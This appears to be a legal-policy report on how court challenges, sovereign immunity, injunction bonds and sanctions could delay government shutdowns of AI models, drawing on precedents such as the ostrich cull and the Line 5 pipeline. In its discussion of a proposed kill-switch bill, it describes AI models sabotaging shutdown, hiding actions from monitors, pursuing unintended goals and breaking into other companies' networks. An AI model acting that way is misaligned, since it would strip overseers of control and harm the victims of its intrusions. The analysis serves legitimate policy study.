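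Mining companies pointed out that inspectors had sometimes issued these orders by mistake. The Court replied that errors can occur in any regulatory program and did not make this procedure unconstitutional, because the statute defined the kind of danger inspectors should look for and gave operators a quick way to object. In a later case, *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed a wait of up to 90 days for a decision after regulators suspended a bank president who had been indicted.

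Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5, would have had a stronger complaint about what followed the order than about the lack of a hearing before it. The letter gave the company no details of the security concern, and the two sides settled the matter in private negotiations. But courts have held for more than a century that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, which weakens any claim that an export control takes away property. Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to a licensing system for AI models. They still advise lawmakers to define what developers are entitled to and when the entitlement begins, since that determines what the government can take away.

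### Statutes that keep judges out

Congress has sometimes gone further and forbidden courts to interfere with urgent government action, or given them a very short deadline. It has done this mainly for banks and pollution, where a few days' delay could defeat the purpose of the action.

| Emergency power | Whether a court can pause it | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a failed bank | No court may restrain the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) when it acts as receiver | The bank has 30 days to sue for the receiver's removal |
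| Cleaning up toxic waste under the Superfund law | Federal courts generally cannot hear a challenge to the clean-up or to an order requiring one | A court can review the order when the government sues to enforce it or to recover its costs |
| Winding up a large failing financial company under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | A judge has 24 hours to rule on the government's petition, and no court may then pause the liquidation | The company has 30 days to appeal |

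The Dodd-Frank procedure is the closest to what someone worried about AI might want. If the company's board does not consent, the Treasury Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal trial court in Washington. The judge considers only whether the Secretary was unreasonable in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the government wins automatically. The procedure seems never to have been used, so nobody knows how carefully a judge could examine a large company's accounts in a day. For an AI system, even 24 hours might be too long unless the developer had to suspend the model while the judge considered the petition.

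The Superfund model has a different weakness. A company that considers a clean-up order unlawful can disobey it and wait for the government to sue, at the risk of large daily fines. General Electric argued that this forced companies to give up their right to a hearing, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in 2010, partly because judges can waive the fines if the company had a good reason to refuse. This works for polluted soil because the government can send its own contractors to clean it up. It would work badly for an AI model on a private company's servers, because the developer could refuse to comply and keep the model running in the meantime.

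Even the strictest of these laws does not keep judges out completely. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), a case about the agency that regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Supreme Court held that a similar ban protects the agency only when it stays within its powers. A plaintiff can therefore claim that the agency exceeded its powers, and a judge must then decide whether the ban applies.

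The judge may also be able to issue a temporary order before deciding whether the court has jurisdiction. In 1946 a federal judge issued a restraining order against a coal miners' strike, although a statute restricted injunctions in labor disputes. The union ignored the order. The Supreme Court upheld contempt penalties the following year, partly on the ground that a court can preserve existing conditions while it determines whether it has jurisdiction. Similarly, a developer that received a doubtful order to keep a model running would be safer asking a higher court to lift the order than ignoring it.

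The United States has no such statute for AI. The existing statutes also protect only public agencies, so none would help a private developer that decided to shut down its own model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the government express power to shut down AI systems. The summary from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, is narrower in that the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after finding that an incident had already occurred.

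The bill would apply to models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover their operators only if they sold access to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

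Any of four kinds of incident could trigger an emergency order:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

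The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it might cover a customer-service model that offers refunds against instructions, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It would almost certainly cover a model that breaks into a customer's network on its own initiative. None of the four clearly covers the June 2026 case, in which people had found a way to misuse a model but no attack had been reported. The Commerce Department could still use an is-informed letter in that case.

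Incidents during structured testing don't count. This could exclude cases like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's testing. The government would probably argue that an attack on another company's computers falls outside structured testing, but a developer could dispute that in court.

After an order, the developer would have to act as soon as practicable to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The duty to preserve the weights is one of the bill's best features, because it removes the strongest reason for a judge to intervene on the first day.

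Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at 2 p.m. on a Monday. The developer can petition for reconsideration until 2 p.m. on Wednesday, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If it petitions at the deadline, the Secretary has five days to answer, until the following Monday, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

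The clause that keeps the order in force applies only to the petition to the Secretary. The bill does not forbid the D.C. Circuit from staying the order during its review, and federal appeals courts normally have that power. Their rules let a single judge consider such a request in an exceptional case when there is no time to assemble a panel. A developer could therefore ask for a stay on Monday evening. The request might well fail, because the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's label on Anthropic in April 2026 and would probably be even more cautious about a dangerous model. But a bill meant for emergencies should specify whether the court can stay the order. Congress could rule out a stay by copying the ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, though a mistaken order would then remain in force until the final ruling.

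The bill lets only the company that received the order challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. A customer such as Legion might try an ordinary trial court instead. The government would answer that Congress had chosen one court and one plaintiff, and judges often accept that argument. But unlike the export control statute, the bill doesn't exempt these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court that reviewed an order could examine the evidence and the Secretary's reasoning much more closely than in the Changji case.

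A developer that disobeyed an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That may be too little to deter the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was about $55 million a day in early 2026 and has grown since. The government could also ask a federal trial court to enforce the order, but that would still bring the shutdown before a judge.

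Rasser proposes a slower alternative, in which an expert agency would have 72 hours to check a claimed danger before issuing a temporary order and would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Missed deadlines would end the restriction, whereas under the Lieu and Moran bill the developer's model stays switched off if an official does nothing. Rasser's version protects better against a careless or vindictive government, and it suits a disputed weakness like the one in Fable 5. It would be a poor fit for a model already spreading through other people's computers, because the three-day check could take longer than many lawsuits over a temporary restraining order.

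On 6 August Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass the bill that year, citing recent attacks by AI agents (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The only version in Congress's official record is H.R. 9917, introduced in July. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Recall powers in the European Union

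The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities power over dangerous AI models. From 2 August 2026, Article 93 allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict access to it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 79 gives national authorities a similar power over individual AI systems that present a risk. They can give the operator up to 15 working days to act, and impose provisional restrictions themselves if it does not.

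The Commission's powers were designed for product safety rather than for an emergency that requires action within hours. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider before it demands anything, and it cannot switch off a model on servers in Virginia. A recall would apply only to the European market, so a provider could comply and keep the same copies running for customers elsewhere.

A provider that objected would sue in the EU's General Court. Under the EU treaties, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision it challenges, but the court's president can suspend the decision if the provider shows a plausible case and an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm. The president also weighs the interests on both sides. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, asked the court to suspend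 its designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The president refused in February 2024, about 12 weeks later, because ByteDance had not shown urgency.

Amazon had more success at first. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended its duty to publish information about the advertisements on its site. The Commission appealed, and six months later the vice-president of the EU's highest court lifted the suspension because the public interest in the rule outweighed the harm to Amazon. A judge would have far less reason to allow a six-month delay for a model that was injuring people than for a public archive of advertisements. But the General Court's rules allow its president to suspend a decision before the Commission has replied, so a provider could ask for the European equivalent of an order without notice on the day of a recall.

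## Whether sovereign immunity and injunction bonds stop suits brought for delay

Even if a statute leaves judges free to review a shutdown, a government can invoke sovereign immunity, and a federal judge can require the plaintiff to post an injunction bond. Neither does much to stop someone who sues mainly for delay. Immunity mostly defeats claims for money, which such a plaintiff doesn't need to make, and judges often set the bond at a token sum.

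### Immunity from court orders

*Public Law 94-574* (1976) waived most of the federal government's immunity from court orders. Under the United States Code's *Right of review* (2017), a court may not dismiss a claim "seeking relief other than money damages" merely because it is against the United States. A request to halt a shutdown is such a claim. Judge Lin could therefore hear Anthropic's challenge to its blacklisting and restrain 17 federal agencies.

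The waiver doesn't apply if another law that allows suits against the government rules out the order the plaintiff wants. Most claims on government contracts, for example, belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and generally can't make an agency keep performing a contract. The government raised this objection against Anthropic, but Lin rejected it because the company was challenging the policies behind the blacklisting, not asking her to enforce a contract. A developer whose only complaint was that an agency had stopped using its model in breach of contract could probably win only money.

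The waiver of sovereign immunity also does not cover export controls, because Congress exempted them from the provisions that contain it. Challengers can still bring an *ultra vires* claim, which avoids immunity on the theory that an official who exceeds the powers Congress granted is not acting for the government.

States have their own immunity, which Congress's waiver does not affect. Plaintiffs usually get around it by suing a state official under *Ex parte Young* (1908), in which the US Supreme Court let railroad shareholders sue Minnesota's attorney general to stop him from enforcing rates they considered unconstitutional. The Court treated an official who enforces an unconstitutional law as acting without the state's authority. In July 2026, xAI used the same approach to sue Minnesota's current attorney general over the state's law on AI-generated nude images.

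*Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) limits this route because the Supreme Court held that a federal judge cannot order state officials to obey their own state's law. If a state official ordered a developer to switch off a model, and the developer thought the official had violated both the First Amendment and a state statute, a federal judge could block the order on the first ground but not the second. The developer could still take the second claim to a state court, if that state allows such suits.

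The government's immunity from damages can even help a plaintiff get an emergency order, because a court is more likely to treat a loss as irreparable if the government will never repay it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on this reasoning in Anthropic's case. The company's chief financial officer had projected that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

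If Congress wanted fewer injunctions against emergency shutdowns, it could promise prompt compensation for mistaken shutdowns. A judge would then have less reason to keep a model running to protect a company's revenue, but compensation would not help a hospital if the shutdown endangered its patients.

### Damages after a wrongful shutdown

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. Courts first ask whether a statute, regulation or policy required the official to take a specific action. If not, they ask whether the official's choice was of a kind that involves policy. Deciding how much danger justifies switching off an AI system is almost certainly that kind of choice, so the government would not be liable if an official overestimated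 the danger.

Sovereign immunity might not stop a suit if an official skipped a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the agency had no discretion to ignore that requirement. A developer could make the same argument if the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order under the AI Kill Switch Act without the finding that the bill requires.

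Customers would face another obstacle because the 1946 act excludes claims for interference with contract rights. Anyone who wants to sue under the act must first submit a claim to the agency, which has six months to respond.

The other way to seek money from the government is under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Model weights could qualify as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. But courts have often refused compensation when the government acted in an emergency. In 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it did not have to pay the owners. The Court had ruled similarly in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), after Virginia ordered landowners to cut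 down red cedars that spread a disease to apple orchards.

The order in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) was closer to a suspension. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines that were not essential to the war effort to close, hoping the miners would move to more useful work. The Court refused to compensate the owners, partly because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. A developer that had to stop running its model but kept the weights would be in a similar position. A developer that had to delete the weights would have a stronger claim, because it would have no model left to restart.

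The emergency exception has uncertain limits. In 2023 a federal appeals court denied compensation under the U.S. Constitution to a Texas woman whose house the police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case the following year, but Justice Sotomayor wrote that it remained an open question when the police must pay for such damage. A developer whose model turned out to be harmless would argue there had been no real emergency.

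None of these claims would delay a shutdown. The Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally have no reason to block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. A plaintiff who wants delay will therefore sue on other grounds, such as free speech or the limits of an agency's powers.

### Developers acting on government orders

Sovereign immunity does not protect a private developer that decides on its own to switch off a model. A developer that acts on a government order is somewhat better protected. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a company was not liable for washing away part of a family's land while building dikes for the government in the Missouri River. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney summarizes the rule as protecting contractors from liability for acts that the government lawfully "authorized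 and directed".

The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that this protection, which lawyers often called contractor immunity, is not a true immunity. Detainees at an immigration detention center in Colorado had sued GEO Group, the company that runs it, in 2014 over what they said was forced labor. GEO replied that it had followed the government's instructions. A trial judge rejected this defense in October 2022, and GEO tried to appeal immediately, as a defendant with true immunity often can. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* offers "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). The ruling came more than 11 years after the suit began, and GEO must still go through a trial before it can appeal the point.

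The Court reasoned that sovereign immunity protects a government even when it breaks the law (Mayer Brown, 2026), whereas *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if the government had valid authority to give the instruction. If a court later found a shutdown order illegal, a developer that had followed it could lose this defense.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows two more weaknesses. Anthropic received the order as a regulated company, not as a government contractor, and it is unclear whether *Yearsley* protects regulated companies. The order also restricted only foreigners' access, so an American customer who sued could argue that the government had never directed Anthropic to turn the models off for Americans.

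Contract law would probably protect the developer better. Many commercial contracts excuse a party that stops performing to obey the law, and even without such a clause, courts may excuse the party if a government order has made performance impracticable. Congress can also write protection into a statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which President Trump used against TikTok, shields people from liability for what they do in good-faith reliance on an order issued under it.

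These defenses mainly concern damages. A judge would be very reluctant to make the developer disobey a government's shutdown order while it is in force, so a customer who wants the model back would usually have to get the order blocked first.

### How judges set injunction bonds

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction only if the applicant gives security. The judge sets the amount he or she "considers proper" to cover the costs and damages of a party later found to have been wrongfully restrained. The federal government does not have to give security.

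Courts have read this language less strictly than it sounds. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware has called the requirement "almost mandatory". The one that covers California lets the judge decide how much security to require, "if any". According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025), judges often require nothing when they think a mistaken order would not harm the defendant, and sometimes ask for a nominal sum instead.

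Bond amounts can look arbitrary. *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* (Overley, 2025) describes two groups of retirees who sued separately in the 1990s over cuts to their benefits. One group had to post $250 and the other $7 million, the amount the company would have to pay out each year while the order lasted.

In Anthropic's case against the Department of War, the court set the bond at $100. The government had asked for security, arguing that an injunction might force it to spend money on AI services it no longer wanted. Judge Lin answered that her order did not require the government to buy anything, so it had shown no cost. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) gave Anthropic 11 days to pay. The bond made no difference to the decision to sue, because the company stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

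A developer with a dangerous model could show much more harm than the government did, but it would need to have evidence ready. *Sprint v. CAT Communications* shows the risk of not having it. Sprint, a long-distance carrier, said that customers of CAT, a small local phone company, were making long-distance calls on Sprint's network without paying. In May 2000 a judge ordered CAT to block the calls and set Sprint's bond at $250,000. CAT had warned that blocking would be expensive but filed no sworn evidence, so the judge dismissed its estimate as "mere conjecture". By November 2001 CAT put the cost at more than $2.7 million.

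A new judge lifted the injunction in 2002 and raised the bond to $4.95 million to cover the costs that had built up. In *Sprint Communications Company L.P. v. CAT Communications International, Inc*, Scirica (2003) reversed the increase. He reasoned that plaintiffs learn from the bond the most they will have to pay if they lose, and that raising it afterwards exposes them to a liability they never accepted. CAT could therefore recover at most $250,000, about 5% of the amount the trial judge had set.

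A defendant may get nothing if the judge sets no bond. The California-based appeals court called this a "well-settled rule" in a 1976 case, *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc* (reproduced by OpenJurist). The Supreme Court had recognized an exception for malicious suits in a much older case from Louisiana, summarized by Justia. A developer could try to use that exception against someone who sued purely for delay, but would have to prove malice in another lawsuit.

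Public bodies can also lose more from an injunction than the bond covers. Quimbee's *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board* describes a valve manufacturer's challenge to the specifications for plumbing work at an Illinois prison. The state board in charge of the project asked for a $50,000 bond, but the judge required $5,000 and halted the project. After an appeals court lifted the injunction, the lowest bid for the work was $270,000, up from $214,000. The bond could cover less than a tenth of that $56,000 increase.

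Collecting on a bond also takes time. The U.S. Department of Justice advises its lawyers that nobody owes anything on a bond until a final judgment for the restrained party. In *State of Alabama Siegelman v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Birch recounts that an appeals court dissolved an injunction against the agency in 1989, and that the agency was back before the same court two years later, arguing about the bond.

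### The 2025 memorandum on larger bonds

On 6 March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to ask for much larger injunction bonds. The White House's *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* says that activist groups were bringing meritless suits "without any repercussions when they fail". It directs agencies to request security equal to the government's potential costs and damages whenever they can show such costs in an injunction suit, barring extraordinary circumstances. Senator Chuck Grassley supported the policy in a letter to the attorney general, arguing that bonds protect defendants from mistaken orders and deter frivolous lawsuits.

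Some supporters openly wanted to price opponents out of court. Overley quotes Daniel Huff, a former White House legal adviser, who said in a 2024 video that activists "can't post a $100 million bond". Small nonprofits facing a $32 million bond request in an immigration case objected that a bond that large would keep them out of court, and said the government was trying to cut funding without letting a judge review the decision.

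Overley examined the dockets of roughly 140 lawsuits against the administration at the end of March 2025 and found nearly 20 requests for bonds. The judges who had ruled by then set amounts from nothing to $100 for each plaintiff state. The $100 rate produced a total of $1,900 in a case that 19 states brought over the firing of recently hired federal workers. A judge in Washington state required no bond in a dispute over refugee services, although the government had pointed to almost $4 billion in funding. The judge reasoned that the order only made the government spend money Congress had already set aside.

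Overley's count covers only the first weeks of the policy, and some of the refusals came before the memorandum. Lin's $100 bond a year later suggests that judges had not changed their approach much. Injunctions also remained common. Judges had issued 50 nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration by mid-2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*. That figure doesn't measure how many plaintiffs the threat of a large bond discouraged from suing.

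In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a stronger measure, which would have stopped courts from enforcing contempt findings against anyone who disobeyed an injunction issued without security. Contempt, which can bring fines or jail, is the main way judges enforce their orders. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a judge could avoid this limit in future cases by requiring a bond of one dollar. Congress left the provision out of the final law.

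Refusing to require large bonds makes sense in most of these cases, because the government's main cost was having to spend money that Congress had approved. A court is more likely to demand a substantial bond from someone who wants to keep a dangerous AI system running. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a $10,000 bond for a nonprofit that had challenged logging in a national forest, and it refused to exempt all nonprofits from bonds. But an applicant who gets a temporary restraining order at night, with nobody there to represent the developer, may not be asked for a bond.

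### What a bond would cover in a three-day delay

Suppose a hospital chain gets a court order requiring a developer to keep a dangerous model running for three days. The developer uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each and pays 40 engineers $150 an hour to watch the model around the clock. Meanwhile, the model breaks into the networks of 30 other companies, which spend $4 million each on repairs. These figures are invented.

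| Loss over 72 hours | Calculation | Amount | Would the bond cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10,000 × 72 × $2 | $1,440,000 | Yes |
| Engineers | 40 × 72 × $150 | $432,000 | Yes |
| Other companies' repairs | 30 × $4 million | $120,000,000 | No, because these companies were not restrained |

The developer's own costs come to $1,872,000. If the judge sets the bond at $100, as Lin did, the developer can recover $100. If the judge accepts all the developer's figures, the hospital chain risks $1,872,000, while the harm to other companies is 64 times as large. The gap could be wider, because customers' fees during the three days would reduce the developer's loss, perhaps to zero, without reducing the cost of the repairs.

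The 30 companies can't claim on the bond, because Rule 65(c) protects only a party that a court has wrongfully restrained. They might sue the developer, which could then argue that the money it paid them was part of its own loss. But it could still recover no more than $1,872,000 in total.

Even a bond for the developer's full costs might not deter the hospital chain. If a three-day outage would cost the chain $3 million, it would gain from the order even if it were certain to lose the case and forfeit the whole bond. An advocate for the model who had no money could not post the bond, however good the legal argument. Large bonds therefore exclude poor plaintiffs more reliably than they deter people who sue for delay.

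The mismatch is worse when a government has ordered the shutdown and the developer sues to block it. An injunction would then restrain the government, which pays nothing to keep the model running on the developer's servers. The government might have to spend money on an emergency response, but would otherwise have few losses to cite in a bond request.

English courts come closer to covering the right loss. A plaintiff seeking an interim injunction must normally promise to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong, and the judge should also consider requiring a promise to compensate outsiders harmed by it. In the example, that could expose the hospital chain to the $120 million. Few plaintiffs could credibly promise that much overnight, so applying the English approach strictly would also block many justified suits. A promise of money also wouldn't help if the model killed people.

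An American judge can consider the public only when deciding whether to issue the injunction. The Justice Department maintains that a court should refuse an injunction that would damage the public interest. A developer's lawyer should therefore describe the danger to other people before arguing about the bond.

### Sanctions for abusive suits

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure directly targets suits brought for delay. Whoever signs a court paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as causing "unnecessary delay". A judge can fine violators or make them pay the other side's legal costs.

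The sanctions procedure is too slow for an emergency. A party that wants sanctions must first send its motion to the opponent, who then has 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing. A plaintiff could get a restraining order without notice, hold up a shutdown for the order's full 14 days, and withdraw the suit before the other side could file its motion. Judges can also start the process themselves, but if the plaintiff drops the case first, they can't impose a fine on their own initiative.

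Rule 11 also allows serious arguments for changing the law. A court probably wouldn't punish a lawyer for arguing that an AI system should count as a person, since several judges have written sympathetically about similar arguments for animals. Courts are much more likely to punish a lawyer who lies about the facts, for instance by swearing that a shutdown would endanger patients who don't exist.

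Federal judges also have an inherent power to punish bad faith. In the 1980s the owner of a Louisiana television station tried to escape an agreement to sell it through a sham transfer of property and a series of baseless filings. A judge ordered him to pay almost $1 million in legal fees, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), about eight years after the buyer sued.

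Courts can require people who repeatedly file hopeless cases to get permission before suing again. One way to qualify as a vexatious litigant in California is to lose at least five lawsuits in seven years without a lawyer. Federal judges can issue similar orders after notifying the person and compiling a record of earlier abuse. These orders could stop a serial petitioner, but not someone filing a first case or a group that finds a new plaintiff each time.

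Since 2025 the government has threatened sanctions more widely. In March of that year, Trump told the attorney general to seek them against lawyers and firms that bring "frivolous, unreasonable and vexatious litigation" against the United States. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that civil rights plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction can't make the other side pay their legal fees if the case then becomes moot. The National Law Review's *Two New Procedural Wrinkles That May Disincentivize Challenges to Federal Policies* expects the ruling and the memorandum on bonds to discourage some challenges. Both would matter most to nonprofits with small budgets. A company that earns millions of dollars a day from a model could pay its own lawyers and still profit from a week's delay.

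## How long litigation has held up urgent safety measures, and how fast appeals ended the delay

Immunity, bonds and sanctions would stop few suits, so the danger depends mainly on how long a suit can delay a shutdown. In comparable cases, the delay has ranged from none to more than six years.

| Measure | Decision | First court order against it | End of the delay | Total from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
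| US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 | None | No delay | 0 |
| US ban on foreign DC-10 airliners | June 1979 | A 1981 ruling, after the ban had ended | No delay | 0 |
| Slaughter of Shambo, a Welsh temple bull | 3 May 2007 | 16 July 2007 | 26 July 2007 | 84 days |
| Cull of about 400 Canadian ostriches | 31 December 2024 | About 1 February 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 310 days |
| Closure of the Line 5 oil pipeline | November 2020 | 17 December 2025 | Pipeline still open | More than 6 years |
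| US ban on Juul e-cigarettes | 23 June 2022 | 24 June 2022 | The agency dropped the ban in June 2024 | Permanent |

### The ostrich cull

In December 2024, tests found H5N1 avian flu in two dead ostriches on a farm in British Columbia. On 31 December, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency ordered the farm to dispose of its whole flock by 1 February 2025. The farm sued, and the Federal Court stayed the order around the deadline. The farm lost its case on 13 May and its appeal on 21 August, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear it on 6 November. Animal Justice, a campaign group, describes a video in which gunshots can be heard at the farm that night.

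Universal Ostrich Farms lost in every court but still kept its ostriches alive for nine months past the deadline for culling them. Judges repeatedly paused the cull because killing the birds would have made the next appeal pointless. Roussel (2025) granted a stay for that reason in June, in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency*. Her other reason was that the law capped compensation at $3,000 a bird, while the farm put the average price at about $7,500. For a stay, the farm's arguments only had to be better than frivolous. She also ordered a fast hearing, and the appeals court ruled nine weeks later.

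By September the agency had stronger evidence of harm. Another judge of the same court refused a further stay in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (Heckman, 2025). Heckman found that the virus had probably contaminated the whole pasture and that the owners had failed to keep wild birds away from the flock. The outbreak was also blocking poultry exports from British Columbia to several countries. The farm answered that no ostrich had died or shown symptoms since mid-January, and promised to keep the quarantine in place. Heckman did not think the promise would remove the danger, and feared that another stay would encourage other farms to ask for one.

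His refusal didn't end the delay. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* shows that the farm asked for a stay on 23 September and a single judge paused the cull the next day. Administrative Law Matters' *Staying the Ostrich Cull* points out that she did so without considering whether the farm met the test for a stay. But she left the birds in the agency's custody, so the owners no longer controlled the quarantine. A judge who wanted to preserve an AI system could similarly let the developer isolate it.

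Court orders explain only part of the delay. No stay seems to have been in force for 38 days in May and June, though the agency had agreed to wait for some or all of that time. The same seems true of the 16 days after the farm lost its appeal and the 12 days between Heckman's refusal and the Supreme Court's order. These gaps add up to 66 of the 278 days after the deadline. The agency needed time and police protection to kill hundreds of birds, but a developer could stop its model during the first gap.

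### Shambo and Juul

Shambo, a bullock at a Hindu temple in Wales, tested positive for bovine tuberculosis in the spring of 2007. The Welsh government issued a slaughter notice on 3 May and decided on 3 July to enforce it despite the monks' objections, according to WWRN's *'Sacred' bullock Shambo is saved*. On 16 July a High Court judge ruled for the monks, as Milmo (2007) reported in *Shambo the bull wins legal fight for life*.

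The government appealed at once. Three judges heard the case in Cardiff that week and reversed the ruling on Monday 23 July. A BBC report archived by News Sniffer quotes Lord Justice Pill's finding that the minister could refuse an exception even though the monks would regard the slaughter as sacrilege. Vets killed Shambo three days later. Most of the 84 days had passed before any court ruled, and the appeal took only a week. Shambo was alone in a pen throughout, so the risk of waiting was low.

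The Juul case moved much faster at the start. On 23 June 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered Juul to take its e-cigarettes off the market. Juul asked for an emergency stay, and the D.C. Circuit granted an administrative stay on 24 June (*Juul Labs, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, 2022). According to Convenience Store News' *JUUL Products Can Stay on the Market as Challenge Plays Out*, the FDA then had until 7 July to respond and Juul had until 12 July to reply. Juul would therefore have kept selling for at least 18 days before the judges considered whether the ban was lawful.

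They never had to decide, because on 5 July the FDA suspended its own order (MPR News, *FDA temporarily suspends order banning Juul cigarettes*, 2022), having found scientific issues that needed more review. The court put the case on hold two days later (Law360, *D.C. Circuit Stays Juul's Challenge To E-Cigs Ban*, 2022). The FDA withdrew the ban in June 2024 and authorized several Juul products in July 2025. The agency's retreat suggests that the order had been premature, which is the kind of mistake stays are meant to catch, although a critic of the courts could say that one day's work by Juul's lawyers defeated a public health measure.

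### The Line 5 pipeline

The Line 5 pipeline carries up to 540,000 barrels of oil and natural gas liquids a day, and part of it lies on the bed of the Straits of Mackinac, between Lake Michigan and Lake Huron. An anchor dented it in 2018. In November 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan revoked the right of the pipeline's owner, Enbridge, to use the lakebed and gave the company 180 days to stop.

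Enbridge sued that month and kept pumping after the deadline passed in May 2021. The case history in *Enbridge Energy v. Whitmer* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, mentions no court order protecting the company until 17 December 2025, when Judge Robert Jonker ruled that pipeline safety is a federal matter. For the first five years, Michigan's order failed because only Enbridge could stop the oil, so the state needed a court to make it obey. The state filed a suit for that purpose, spent about a year arguing over which court should hear it, and then dropped it.

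Michigan's own defense also added to the delay. The state argued that sovereign immunity barred Enbridge's suit, and it lost repeatedly until the US Supreme Court rejected its appeal in March 2026, according to *Supreme Court rules for Michigan in its fight to shut down* (Sherman, 2026). Michigan had filed a separate lawsuit in 2019, which Enbridge moved to federal court in December 2021. An appeals court sent that case back to a Michigan court in June 2024 because Enbridge had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in April 2026.

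Whitmer appealed Jonker's ruling in January (Bloomberg Law, *Michigan Governor Appeals Loss Over Enbridge's Line 5 Regulation*, 2026). In September oil was still flowing, and she was urging Enbridge to shut the line "within months" (ABC News, *Whitmer rethinks Line 5 tunnel permits, ramps up shutdown pleas*, 2026). Much of the dispute now concerns Enbridge's plan to move the pipe into a tunnel. On 24 November the Daily News reported that Whitmer had stopped work on the state's environmental permits (*Citing legal concerns, Whitmer orders EGLE to halt Line 5 tunnel permit*, 2026). By 4 December Michigan had refused an essential permit (Mattalian, *Line 5 Pipeline Permit Challenges Continue Across the Great Lakes*, 2026).

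A judge did once shut Enbridge's pipeline quickly. In June 2020 a Michigan court issued a restraining order that stopped the oil until the company met safety requirements, Sherman reports. Enbridge obeyed that order but defied the governor's order a year later. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers could likewise defy a government's shutdown order, and a quick court order would then speed up the shutdown.

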